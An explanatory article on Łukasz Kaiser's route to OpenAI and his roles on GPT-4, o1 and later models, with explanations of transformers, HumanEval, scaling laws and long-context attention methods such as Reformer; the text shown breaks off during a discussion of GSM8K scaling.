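# Łukasz Kaiser's work on GPT-4 and OpenAI's language models

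## Kaiser's route to OpenAI and the ideas behind GPT-4

Łukasz Kaiser is a computer scientist who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-4 and most other large language models. Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the model's credits list him as "Long context lead", a role concerned with how much text the model can take into account at once.

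### From automata theory to OpenAI

Before moving to machine learning, Kaiser worked in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract machines and what they can compute. The biography published with OpenAI Forum's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a recording of a talk he gave to a community that OpenAI runs, lists a master's degree from the University of Wrocław, a doctorate from RWTH Aachen in 2008 and a tenured research post at Université Paris Diderot. He joined Google in late 2013, worked in its Google Brain research group, and co-wrote TensorFlow, a widely used software library for building neural networks, as well as the transformer paper and several papers on long sequences. In the talk, he still compares neural network designs much as an automata theorist would, by how much memory and computation each one has for every word it processes.

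Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked at Google Brain from 2013 until he left for the newly formed OpenAI in 2015, according to Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). Kaiser has said that Sutskever, once his manager at Google, invited him to OpenAI several times. Secondary accounts disagree on the month he joined, but a research paper from July 2021 already lists OpenAI as his affiliation. OpenAI still introduced him as one of its researchers in October 2025. The undated page for *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, describes him as a former researcher at both Google and OpenAI but gives no departure date.

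### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually make one token each, and rarer ones split into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Before 2017 the leading designs for this job were recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. In his OpenAI Forum talk, Kaiser compared such a network to a snail that crawls along the sentence with "a fixed amount of numbers inside its tummy". The summary doesn't grow with the sentence, so details from the beginning fade. The design is also slow to train, because each step must wait for the one before. The transformer's inventors set out to overcome these limits, according to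 NVIDIA, whose chief executive hosted them on a panel in 2024.

The transformer drops the running summary. Kaiser's second snail packs every word it meets onto its shell and can look back at all of them. The transformer does this with an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a relevance score against every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend the earlier tokens' information. For example, to continue "The keys that Marta left in the car" with "were" and not "was", a model needs more information from "keys" than from "car", and attention can give "keys" the larger weight even though it comes six words before "car". A transformer repeats the operation over many layers. During training it can process all the tokens of a text at the same time, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel. But the number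 of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

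Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token over a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 3.0 (with natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.0 to about 37%.

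A pretrained model learns to continue text, not specifically to answer questions. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's release announcement, describes training data that includes correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and contradictory statements. A model trained on this mixture may respond to a question in ways the user didn't want. OpenAI therefore added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For GPT-4, OpenAI added another reward for refusing harmful requests, and applied it to permitted requests too so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

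OpenAI found that GPT-4's capabilities came mainly from pretraining. RLHF did not improve its exam results and, without active effort, lowered them. GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before RLHF, but this calibration was worse afterwards.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the user's text and the model's reply. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token, unless the model learned the same material during pretraining. The standard GPT-4 of March 2023 had a window of 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768, which it estimated at about 50 pages.

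### Codex and HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021), which places Kaiser at OpenAI, introduced Codex, a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and extra training on Python programs. Kaiser is the 23rd of 58 authors and is not among the six marked as equal contributors, so his authorship shows that he contributed but not what he did. A speaker biography on ing.dk, the site of a Danish engineering newspaper, lists Codex and GPT-4 as his recent work.

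The team collected the training data in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They started from GPT-3 models, expecting the models' knowledge of English to help with instructions in English. To their surprise, this did not improve the final result over starting from scratch, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from. But it made training converge faster, so they kept using GPT-3 as the starting point. A separate production version of Codex ran GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

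To measure the result, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each one gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the code against hidden checks, 7.7 per problem on average. The code counts as correct only if it passes every check. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already held solutions to many published exercises. They ran the code instead of comparing its wording with a reference solution because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

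The score has the name pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Just making k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so the authors drew a larger number n (200 in the paper), counted the correct ones, r, and calculated for each problem

pass@k = 1 − (n − r choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. If two of five attempts are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The published score is the average over all problems.

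With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the original Codex solved 70.2%, but this overstates how useful it would be as a product, because someone has to know which attempt is right, and a programmer waiting for a suggestion usually has no tests to run. The further-trained version scored 44.5% when it made 100 attempts and only the one to which it gave the highest average probability was kept.

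GPT-4, a general model rather than a code specialist, scored 67.0% on HumanEval in 2023 with one attempt per problem. The rise from Codex's 28.8% in under two years is a fair indication of how fast language models were improving at coding when Kaiser arrived. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, though. The Codex team put the problems online in July 2021, and most of GPT-4's training data ran up to September 2021, so GPT-4 could have been trained on copies of them, which was impossible for Codex.

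### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues also found that the loss on unseen code followed a smooth curve, (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13, where N is the model's number of parameters. Each doubling of the model's size cut the loss by about 9%. A fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power is called a scaling law.

For GPT-4, OpenAI used a law in computing power:

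L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative and sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. The factor a sets how much loss additional computation can remove. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict every next word with certainty.

An invented case shows how the prediction works. Suppose three small training runs use 1, 16 and 256 units of computing and finish with losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The loss drops by 1.0 and then by 0.5, so every sixteenfold increase halves the part that computing can remove. That gives b = −0.25, because 16^−0.25 is 0.5, and from there a = 2 and c = 1. Now take a run 10,000 times larger than the biggest of the three, at 2,560,000 units. Raised to the power −0.25, that number is 0.025, and the predicted loss is 2 × 0.025 + 1 =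 1.05. The floor matters a lot over such a distance. Someone who left out c and extended the trend of the last two runs would predict about 0.58, a loss that no amount of computing could reach on the fitted curve. (Real curves are much flatter than this one, and real measurements are noisy.)

A company can train a small model many times with different settings and keep the best, but the largest run is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore aimed for a training system that behaved the same way at every scale. It spent two years rebuilding its training software and used GPT-3.5 as a "test run", which exposed some bugs. It then accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI measured this loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data.

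Users care little about loss, however, so OpenAI also predicted the share of attempts that would pass on a subset of the HumanEval problems, using runs with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Pass rates are harder to predict than loss because a program that is almost right still fails its checks, and OpenAI claimed success only for the subset. It acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as hindsight neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. Earlier models had become worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, a change that could not have been predicted from a smooth loss curve.

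### GPT-4 at its release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report that Willison (2023) counted at 98 pages. The model accepted text and images and produced text. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* states that it could also produce images, but OpenAI's announcement describes only text output. Image input was not yet open to the public, and OpenAI was testing it with a single partner. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the text version at once, while software developers joined a waiting list.

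GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4's output contained invented facts and simple reasoning errors, and that the model had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience once in use.

The technical report disclosed much less about how OpenAI had built the model. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer, pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with RLHF. It withheld the parameter count, architectural details, composition of the data and training method. freeCodeCamp's review of the report contrasts this with the GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, which covered such matters in detail, and relays OpenAI's reasons for withholding the information, which were competition and the safety implications of large models. *From GPT-3 to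 GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the whole series, praises GPT-4's release for its transparency because OpenAI presented test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. OpenAI was fairly open about what GPT-4 could and could not do, even though it said little about how it had built the model.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's total training compute. The fractions 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 are shares of that total, so outsiders could not refit the scaling curve or use it to work out the cost of a similar model.

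## What OpenAI's published credits say Kaiser did

OpenAI kept most of GPT-4's design secret, but it published detailed credits for the people who worked on the model. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler et al., 2023) divides these credits into broad work areas, three of which are relevant to Kaiser: pretraining, long context, and reinforcement learning and alignment. Each area lists its core contributors first, with roles such as "Long context lead", and then the people who worked on particular tasks, by name only. The same person can appear in several lists.

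According to a footnote, all the author lists are in alphabetical order. Josh Achiam is the paper's first author because of his surname, and a name's position doesn't indicate how much that person contributed. Someone who spent a week on a dataset would be listed the same way as someone who spent a year on it.

### Kaiser's four entries on GPT-4

| Work area | Heading | Kaiser's entry | Names under the heading |
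|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data | Name only | 36 |
| Long context | Core contributors | "Long context lead" | Individual roles |
| Long context | Long context research | Name only | 7 |
| Reinforcement Learning & Alignment | Dataset contributions | Name only | 39 |

Only one of the four entries gives Kaiser a role, as long-context lead. Gabriel Goh and Clemens Winter were co-leads, and Ben Wang led the work on attention architecture. Phil Tillet worked on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics chips. OpenAI doesn't explain how a lead differed from a co-lead. The titles suggest that Kaiser had the main responsibility, but they don't show who had which idea or wrote which code. He is also on the seven-person research list, which suggests that he did some of the research himself.

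Long context was a small part of the GPT-4 project. Jakub Pachocki led pretraining overall, the stage that produced most of the model's abilities. In *Jakub and Szymon*, a tribute on his blog, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also credits Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with leading pretraining. It is therefore accurate to call Kaiser "long-context lead for GPT-4" but not "GPT-4 lead".

The "Data" entry is much vaguer. Work on pretraining data can mean finding sources, removing duplicates, filtering out poor text or deciding how much of each kind of text to use. OpenAI doesn't say which of these Kaiser did, and outsiders can't work it out from the data because OpenAI also withheld its composition.

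The alignment section of the credits covers the training that followed pretraining in general, including RLHF, although "alignment" often refers to AI safety. A dataset for that stage might contain maths problems or examples of helpful answers, with no particular connection to safety. OpenAI lists work on model safety and on refusals separately, and Kaiser is on neither list. His alignment entry is therefore evidence that he contributed data, but not that he worked on safety.

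### Where Kaiser's name is missing

Kaiser is also missing from the GPT-4 lists for optimization and architecture, for supervising the training run and for evaluations. His absence from the architecture list is perhaps the most surprising, since he co-invented the transformer. But Wang's role shows that the long-context area included some architectural work, so Kaiser could have influenced the design there without appearing on the architecture list.

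OpenAI doesn't say how much work earned someone a place in the credits. Advice to a colleague, a review of someone's code or an idea from an earlier project might not count. GPT-4's credits also have no separate area for research on reasoning models, which OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to produce a useful chain of thought. When OpenAI launched o1, its first such model, in September 2024, Kaiser wrote that he had been leading "this research with my colleagues for almost 3 years", according to TeamDay's online profile *Lukasz Kaiser*. He would therefore have started in late 2021 or soon after, well before GPT-4 came out, and may have spent much of the GPT-4 period on work that these credits weren't meant to cover.

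Kaiser's absence from a GPT-4 credit list is still weak evidence that he did not have a major role in that work. The lists are detailed, and someone with a major role in evaluations, for example, would probably be on one of them. It would be reasonable to doubt a profile that gave Kaiser such a role without another source, but his absence does not show that he had no influence on those parts of the work.

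Kaiser's earlier research also appears among the report's references. Achiam and colleagues cite at least four papers that he co-wrote:

- the 2017 transformer paper;
- the paper on Universal Transformers, a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones;
- the Codex paper, the source of HumanEval;
- the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems.

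Kaiser helped write the papers that introduced HumanEval and GSM8K, two of the tests OpenAI used on GPT-4, though he is not on the evaluation lists. A citation shows that earlier work was relevant, but not that its authors did anything further for GPT-4. Most of the people the report cites never worked on the model.

### Credits on later models

OpenAI changed the format of its credits several times between 2024 and 2025, so Kaiser's entries are hard to compare across models.

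| Model | Release | Kaiser's entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Language, "Core contributors" |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | Reasoning Research, "Leadership" |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | "Contributors" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | "Contributors" |

OpenAI spells Kaiser's first name "Łukasz" in the o3 credits but "Lukasz" in those for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5, so a text search for one spelling can miss the other.

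*GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the credits for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio. Kaiser is a core contributor to the language work, but that term means less here than it did for GPT-4. OpenAI lists the leads separately, and the core contributors are about 200 names in alphabetical order, without roles. The long-context lead is now Nitish Keskar. OpenAI doesn't say why or when this changed, so it is safest to conclude only that Kaiser held the title for the 2023 model, which wasn't necessarily a permanent job. Three of his former long-context colleagues have lead roles on GPT-4o: Winter for architecture, Goh for science and Tillet for kernels.

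Kaiser's entry for o1 is more prominent. OpenAI lists seven people under "Leadership" in the research credits: Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Kaiser, Mark Chen, Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek is marked "overall".

Kaiser is not among o1's 21 "Foundational Contributors", but this is probably because of the format of the credits. None of the seven research leaders appears in the lists of foundational contributors, core contributors or contributors, which suggests that OpenAI put each researcher in just one group. His absence from o1's safety lists is slightly stronger evidence about what he worked on, because research leaders could appear there too. Zaremba, for example, is also listed under internal red teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. But the missing credit doesn't prove that Kaiser did no safety work.

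Kaiser doesn't appear in the credits for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents the model as a product of larger-scale pretraining and contrasts it with reasoning models such as o1. The credits do include Winter (foundational contributor), Goh and Wang (core contributors to research) and Tillet (core contributor to scaling), who all had named roles in GPT-4's long-context work. Of o1's seven research leaders, Pachocki, Chen and Fedus appear only as executives, and Kaiser, Tworek, Sidor and Zaremba are absent. Different groups seem to have worked on the two kinds of model, with Kaiser on the reasoning side. The credits can't confirm this, but it is a better explanation than an oversight, since three other o1 leaders are missing too.

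Two months later, OpenAI (2025) credited o3 and o4-mini, the next reasoning models, in a single alphabetical list of "Contributors". The list includes Kaiser and Altman, and doesn't distinguish the chief executive from a researcher or an engineer. It also has the name Ally Bennett twice in a row, a small sign that OpenAI didn't check it very carefully. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* has the same kind of list, which again names Kaiser without giving his role. These entries show that OpenAI counted him as a contributor to both releases, but not whether he led anything or which part of GPT-5 he worked on.

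### Did Kaiser lead o1?

OpenAI's credits list Kaiser as one of seven research leaders for o1, with Tworek above the rest. Kaiser's own phrase, "with my colleagues", is consistent with this. It is accurate to say that he "co-led the research behind o1", but the common claim that he "led" o1 is only partly right, because OpenAI credits Tworek with the overall lead.

There is also some evidence that Kaiser did more than manage. Altman writes that Pachocki and Sidor, "together with Ilya and Lukasz", drove the initial ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning breakthrough. He gives only first names, but Ilya is almost certainly Ilya Sutskever, and Kaiser is the only Lukasz in the o1 credits. Those credits list Sutskever as a foundational contributor and the other three under "Leadership", so the two headings don't separate the people who had the early ideas from those who ran the project. Altman's post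 is a tribute to Pachocki and Sidor, so he had little reason to exaggerate Kaiser's share, although he doesn't say what each of the four contributed.

OpenAI Forum's descriptions of Kaiser's role are close to this record. Its event page describes him as "co-developing" reasoning models, and its biography says he "co-invented" them. "Co-invented" is the stronger claim, and a list of leaders can't establish who invented something, but Altman's account gives it some support.

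TeamDay's profile correctly calls Kaiser GPT-4's long-context lead, but it also credits him with leading the team that developed o1 and extends that claim to o3. The o1 claim leaves out Tworek and the other five leaders, even though the profile quotes Kaiser mentioning his colleagues. OpenAI's credits for o3 list him only as a contributor, though he may have had a leadership role.

The profile also gives Kaiser's time at OpenAI as "2021-present", while the podcast Unsupervised Learning describes him as a former OpenAI researcher. It calls him the only one of the transformer paper's eight authors "still engineering at a lab", but Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, returned to Google in August 2024, before o1 came out, to work on its Gemini models.

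Press coverage also described the o1 list imprecisely. In *5 out of 7 leading OpenAI researchers working on new AI models*, Modrzejewski reports an X post in which the economist Marcin Piątkowski shared a screenshot of the leadership list and counted five Poles: Pachocki, Kaiser, Sidor, Tworek and Zaremba. All five are on OpenAI's list, but the article calls the people on it the most important developers, which the heading "Leadership" doesn't establish. The count leaves out all 21 foundational contributors, including Sutskever, whom Altman names as a source of the original ideas. The headline also refers to "new AI models", although the list covers only o1.

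## The long-context work that Kaiser led

OpenAI has never published an account of what Kaiser's long-context team did for GPT-4, but the problem of handling long contexts is well understood, and Kaiser had worked on it for years at Google.

### Why longer contexts cost more

In each layer of a transformer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, it multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The values are the information that it then blends. For a whole text at once, attention is

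Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of one key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large, and softmax turns them into weights. Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called attention heads, in parallel.

QKᵀ is a table of scores with one row and one column for every token. It has about 67 million entries per head at GPT-4's standard length of 8,192 tokens, and about 1.07 billion at the larger version's 32,768. Text four times as long therefore requires sixteen times as many comparisons. The causal mask prevents tokens from drawing on later tokens, so only about half of each table is needed, but the ratio stays almost the same.

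Memory grows more slowly. When a model writes a reply, the software stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. This store grows in proportion to the length of the text. GPT-4's dimensions are undisclosed, so GPT-3 has to serve as a stand-in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives 96 layers and a width of 12,288. With one key and one value per layer and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

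2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

At that rate, the keys and values take about 39 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens and 155 gigabytes for 32,768. GPT-3's parameters would take 350 gigabytes at the same precision. But many users can share one copy of the parameters, while every conversation needs its own keys and values. The real figures for GPT-4 could be much higher or lower.

The sixteenfold increase applies only to attention. A transformer also processes each token separately, and this work grows in proportion to length. In a model of GPT-3's size, it takes roughly 175 billion multiplications per token, one for each parameter. Full attention would add an average of about 10 billion per token in a text of 8,192 tokens, and 39 billion in one of 32,768. The longer text would need about 4.6 times as much computation in total, and attention would require more computation than everything else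 only beyond around 150,000 tokens. For a model like this, memory was probably at least as big an obstacle as computation at GPT-4's lengths.

OpenAI's prices also rose faster than the context length. Pike (2023) reports in *32K of Context in Your Pocket* that filling the standard window cost 24 cents and filling the larger one cost $1.92, eight times as much for four times the text. Prices depend on demand as well as costs, so they are only a rough guide to what the longer context cost OpenAI.

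### Kaiser's earlier papers on long sequences

Kaiser and six colleagues wrote *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018). The team trained transformers to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. This material often ran to tens of thousands of words, so a simple word-matching program first ranked the paragraphs, and the model read as many of the top ones as it could handle. The original transformer used an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. The team kept only the decoder, as the GPT models do.

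They then alternated two kinds of attention that needed less computation. In "local" layers, they divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and each token attended only to its own block. In "memory-compressed" layers, tokens could attend to the whole text, but the model merged every three neighboring keys into one and did the same with the values. This cut the number of comparisons to a third, though the number still grew with the square of the text's length.

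On chips with 16 gigabytes of memory, the plain decoder could read up to 4,000 tokens and the modified one 11,000. The articles also scored higher on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the real article. A standard transformer reading 500 tokens scored 34.2, and the best modified model scored 38.8. Longer input can't explain all of this gain, because the best model also had many extra parameters, which took up so much memory that it could read only 7,500 tokens. A modified model without them read 11,000 tokens and scored 36.2.

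In *Reformer* (2020), Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya tried to avoid the quadratic growth altogether. Kitaev and Kaiser contributed equally. A few high scores usually dominate the attention weights, so in a text of 64,000 tokens it might be enough to compare each token with the 32 or 64 most similar keys. But it is difficult to find those keys without checking all of them.

Reformer does this with locality-sensitive hashing, a way of sorting similar lists of numbers into the same bucket. It uses one list, x, as both the query and (after rescaling) the key, and multiplies it by a random matrix R:

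h(x) = arg max [xR; −xR]

Each column of R is a random direction. The bucket h(x) corresponds to the direction, or the opposite of one, that is closest to the direction of x. For example, if there are two directions and x scores 0.2 on the first and −0.9 on the second, the four candidates are 0.2, −0.9, −0.2 and 0.9. The fourth is the largest, so x goes into the fourth bucket, and a list similar to x would probably go there too.

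The model then sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the sorted list into equal chunks, and compares each token only with those in its own chunk and the one before. Similar tokens sometimes end up in different buckets, so Reformer can repeat the process with new random directions. With chunks of 128 tokens and eight rounds of hashing, it makes at most 2,048 comparisons per token in each attention head, even in a text of 64,000 tokens. The total computation grows in proportion to L log L instead of L², where L is the length of the text.

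Kitaev and colleagues first tried this on a copying task, in which the model had to recall symbols from 512 places earlier. A small model trained and tested with four rounds of hashing was 99.9% accurate. Accuracy was lower when the training and testing methods differed. A model trained with full attention scored 94.8% when tested with eight rounds of hashing and 52.5% with one, while models trained with hashing scored 0.8% when tested with full attention. A company that wanted to use hashing would therefore probably need to train its model that way from the start.

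Reformer also reduces the memory needed for training. Normally, the software keeps the intermediate results of every layer until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. Reformer carries two sets of results, x₁ and x₂, through each layer:

y₁ = x₁ + Attention(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + FeedForward(y₁)

Here FeedForward is the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Given y₁ and y₂, the software can recover x₂ by subtracting FeedForward(y₁) from y₂, and then x₁ by subtracting Attention(x₂) from y₁. It can therefore store only one layer's results and recompute the others when it needs them. This takes extra computation, and it doesn't shrink the store of keys and values that a trained model needs while generating text.

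In an image-generation test, eight rounds of hashing almost matched full attention. Reformers with up to 20 layers could each train on 64,000-token sequences using a single processor core. But standard transformers of that size were too slow and used too much memory to train for comparison, so the evidence that hashing matches full attention comes from much smaller models. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) adapts the Reformer to image classification and describes its efficiency advantage as theoretical and greatest for long sequences.

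Kaiser's third paper on the subject came out after he had moved to OpenAI, but he did the work at Google. In *Sparse is Enough in Scaling Transformers*, Jaszczur, Chowdhery and colleagues (2021) mainly aimed to reduce the computation per token. In the feed-forward part of a standard transformer, many of the intermediate numbers are zero. Jaszczur and colleagues trained a small "controller" to choose which one number in each block of, say, 64 could be nonzero. The computer could then skip the parameters connected to the other 63. They also reduced the computation needed to produce the queries, keys and values.

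At 800 million parameters, the sparse model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one. At 17 billion, it produced a token in 0.18 seconds instead of 3.69, a twentyfold speedup. Training was no faster, and the timings are for CPUs handling one request at a time, whereas commercial services usually run many requests together on GPUs.

Attention would have cancelled out most of these savings on long texts, so Jaszczur and colleagues added Reformer's hashing and reversible layers, along with a small recurrent component that passes information from token to token. They called the result Terraformer. It came close to the best existing system at summarizing whole scientific papers, scoring 45.4 against 46.6 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words. After training to copy numbers of up to 128 digits, Terraformer perfectly copied 93.9% of numbers with 256 to 300 digits, while the standard transformer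 copied none. On long addition, Terraformer got 32.4% right and the standard transformer got none.

### Which method did GPT-4 use?

OpenAI has never said how it extended GPT-4's context. *Efficient Transformers*, a 2020 survey, already covered many designs for more efficient attention. Kaiser's papers show that he knew the problem well, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4 used hashing, reversible layers or any of his other methods.

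The report's references don't settle the question either. Achiam and colleagues cite three relevant techniques:

- FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks so that the chip never has to store the whole table of scores;
- sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones;
- rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens.

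All three are among 34 references attached to one sentence about recent progress in the field. The same group includes PaLM and LLaMA, language models built by OpenAI's competitors, so a citation there doesn't mean that GPT-4 used the work. A plausible guess is that GPT-4 used FlashAttention, because it saves memory without changing the result.

### Accepting a long text and using it well

A model can accept a long text and still miss something important in it. At GPT-4's launch, according to Pike, OpenAI pasted software documentation and the US tax code into the larger version. The company's demonstration showed uses for the longer window, but it did not measure how often the model got things right.

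Nelson Liu and colleagues ran such a test in *Lost in the Middle* (July 2023). They gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. The 8,192-token GPT-4 did better than the other models they tried, but it was still less accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end, even though the whole text fitted in its context window.

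Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early product based on GPT-4, produced some very strange replies in February 2023. Microsoft thought long conversations had confused the model about which questions it was answering.

Newer models seem to be much better at this. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks" and improves its output using its own notes. This is the developer's description, not a test score. The notes may explain part of the result, since they let a model carry information forward without rereading everything.

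### Context windows since GPT-4

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 |
| GPT-4, larger version | March 2023 | 32,768 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 |

The figures for the later models come from the developers' documentation: OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* and *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's input to 922,000 tokens.

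GPT-6 Astra's window is 128 times as long as the standard GPT-4's, so full attention over a filled window would need about 16,000 times as many comparisons. A model with GPT-3's dimensions would need about 5 terabytes to store the keys and values for a full window, and seven times as much computation for attention as for everything else. Today's models very probably store much less per token.

In his October 2025 talk for OpenAI Forum, Kaiser still described the transformer's context as "practically very hard to grow", because of the memory and computation it takes. He also named "the context problem" as one of the main bottlenecks for reasoning models, whose long chains of thought fill up the window. Google had already reported tests of its Gemini 1.5 model with up to 10 million tokens in 2024, so Kaiser must have meant that long contexts were expensive to run. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6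 Astra suggest that they still are. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, but the rate doubles for the whole request if the prompt is longer than 272,000 tokens. Even the doubled rate is lower than the $30 per million that OpenAI lists for the original GPT-4.

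## What Kaiser says scaling pretraining taught

Kaiser draws two lessons from the years when OpenAI made its models bigger. Scaling kept improving the models, but too slowly for some goals. It also produced the models that reasoning models could start from. He made this argument most fully in October 2025, after nearly four years of research on reasoning, so he was explaining a change of direction he had helped bring about.

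### Learning from less data

An earlier version appears in *Future of LLMs?*, a summary by the software company Pathway of a talk Kaiser gave at one of its meetups. The summary is undated but mentions GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. According to Pathway, Kaiser discussed how language models could keep improving if training data became scarce, and argued for better data rather than just more of it. The summary is a paraphrase, and Pathway calls Kaiser a supporter of the company, so it is a weaker guide to his views than a transcript would be.

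In his October 2025 talk for OpenAI Forum, Kaiser built his argument around whether machines can learn from less data. He said a person who had driven around San Francisco as much as its self-driving cars had could drive anywhere in California, but the cars still couldn't take him across the bridge to Berkeley. Scientific research has a similar problem, because a mathematician may find only three or four papers on the objects they want to study.

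Kaiser's answer is to make models "computationally more powerful", with more memory and computation for each word. Adding layers is one way to do this, but he said that a larger model also needs more training data, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. The first papers on scaling laws had suggested that larger models might need less data, and later work corrected this. The later work he had in mind was probably Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study that found that the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

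That finding is about how to use a training budget, though. A larger model usually still beats a smaller one trained on the same text. For example, OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and the largest generally did best. Kaiser conceded that scale helps "a little bit" with learning from less data, but he thought the gain was too small to solve the problem.

### The GSM8K forecast

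Kaiser used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to show how slow scaling could be. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he said, OpenAI's models solved about 35% of them. The trend implied that a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 60%, and the internet didn't hold enough text to train one.

Kaiser was speaking from memory, but his figures can be compared with a paper from the time. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and tested GPT-3 models on it. Its 12 authors include Kaiser, Mark Chen and Jerry Tworek, who later became three of o1's seven research leaders.

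GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, including 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Paid contractors wrote the problems and solutions, sometimes starting from suggestions by GPT-3, and other contractors solved them again to catch mistakes. In a final check, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreements. The team also compared the problems with one another to discourage contractors from reusing a template, since a model could otherwise do well by recognizing the pattern.

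Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the training solutions, then gave each model one attempt at every test problem. Extending the trend in a straight line, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, or 10,000 trillion, to solve 80%. They called this a naive extrapolation. They also reported that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6%. A line through those two points gives

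solve rate (%) ≈ 20.6 + 9.5 × log₁₀(N / 6 billion)

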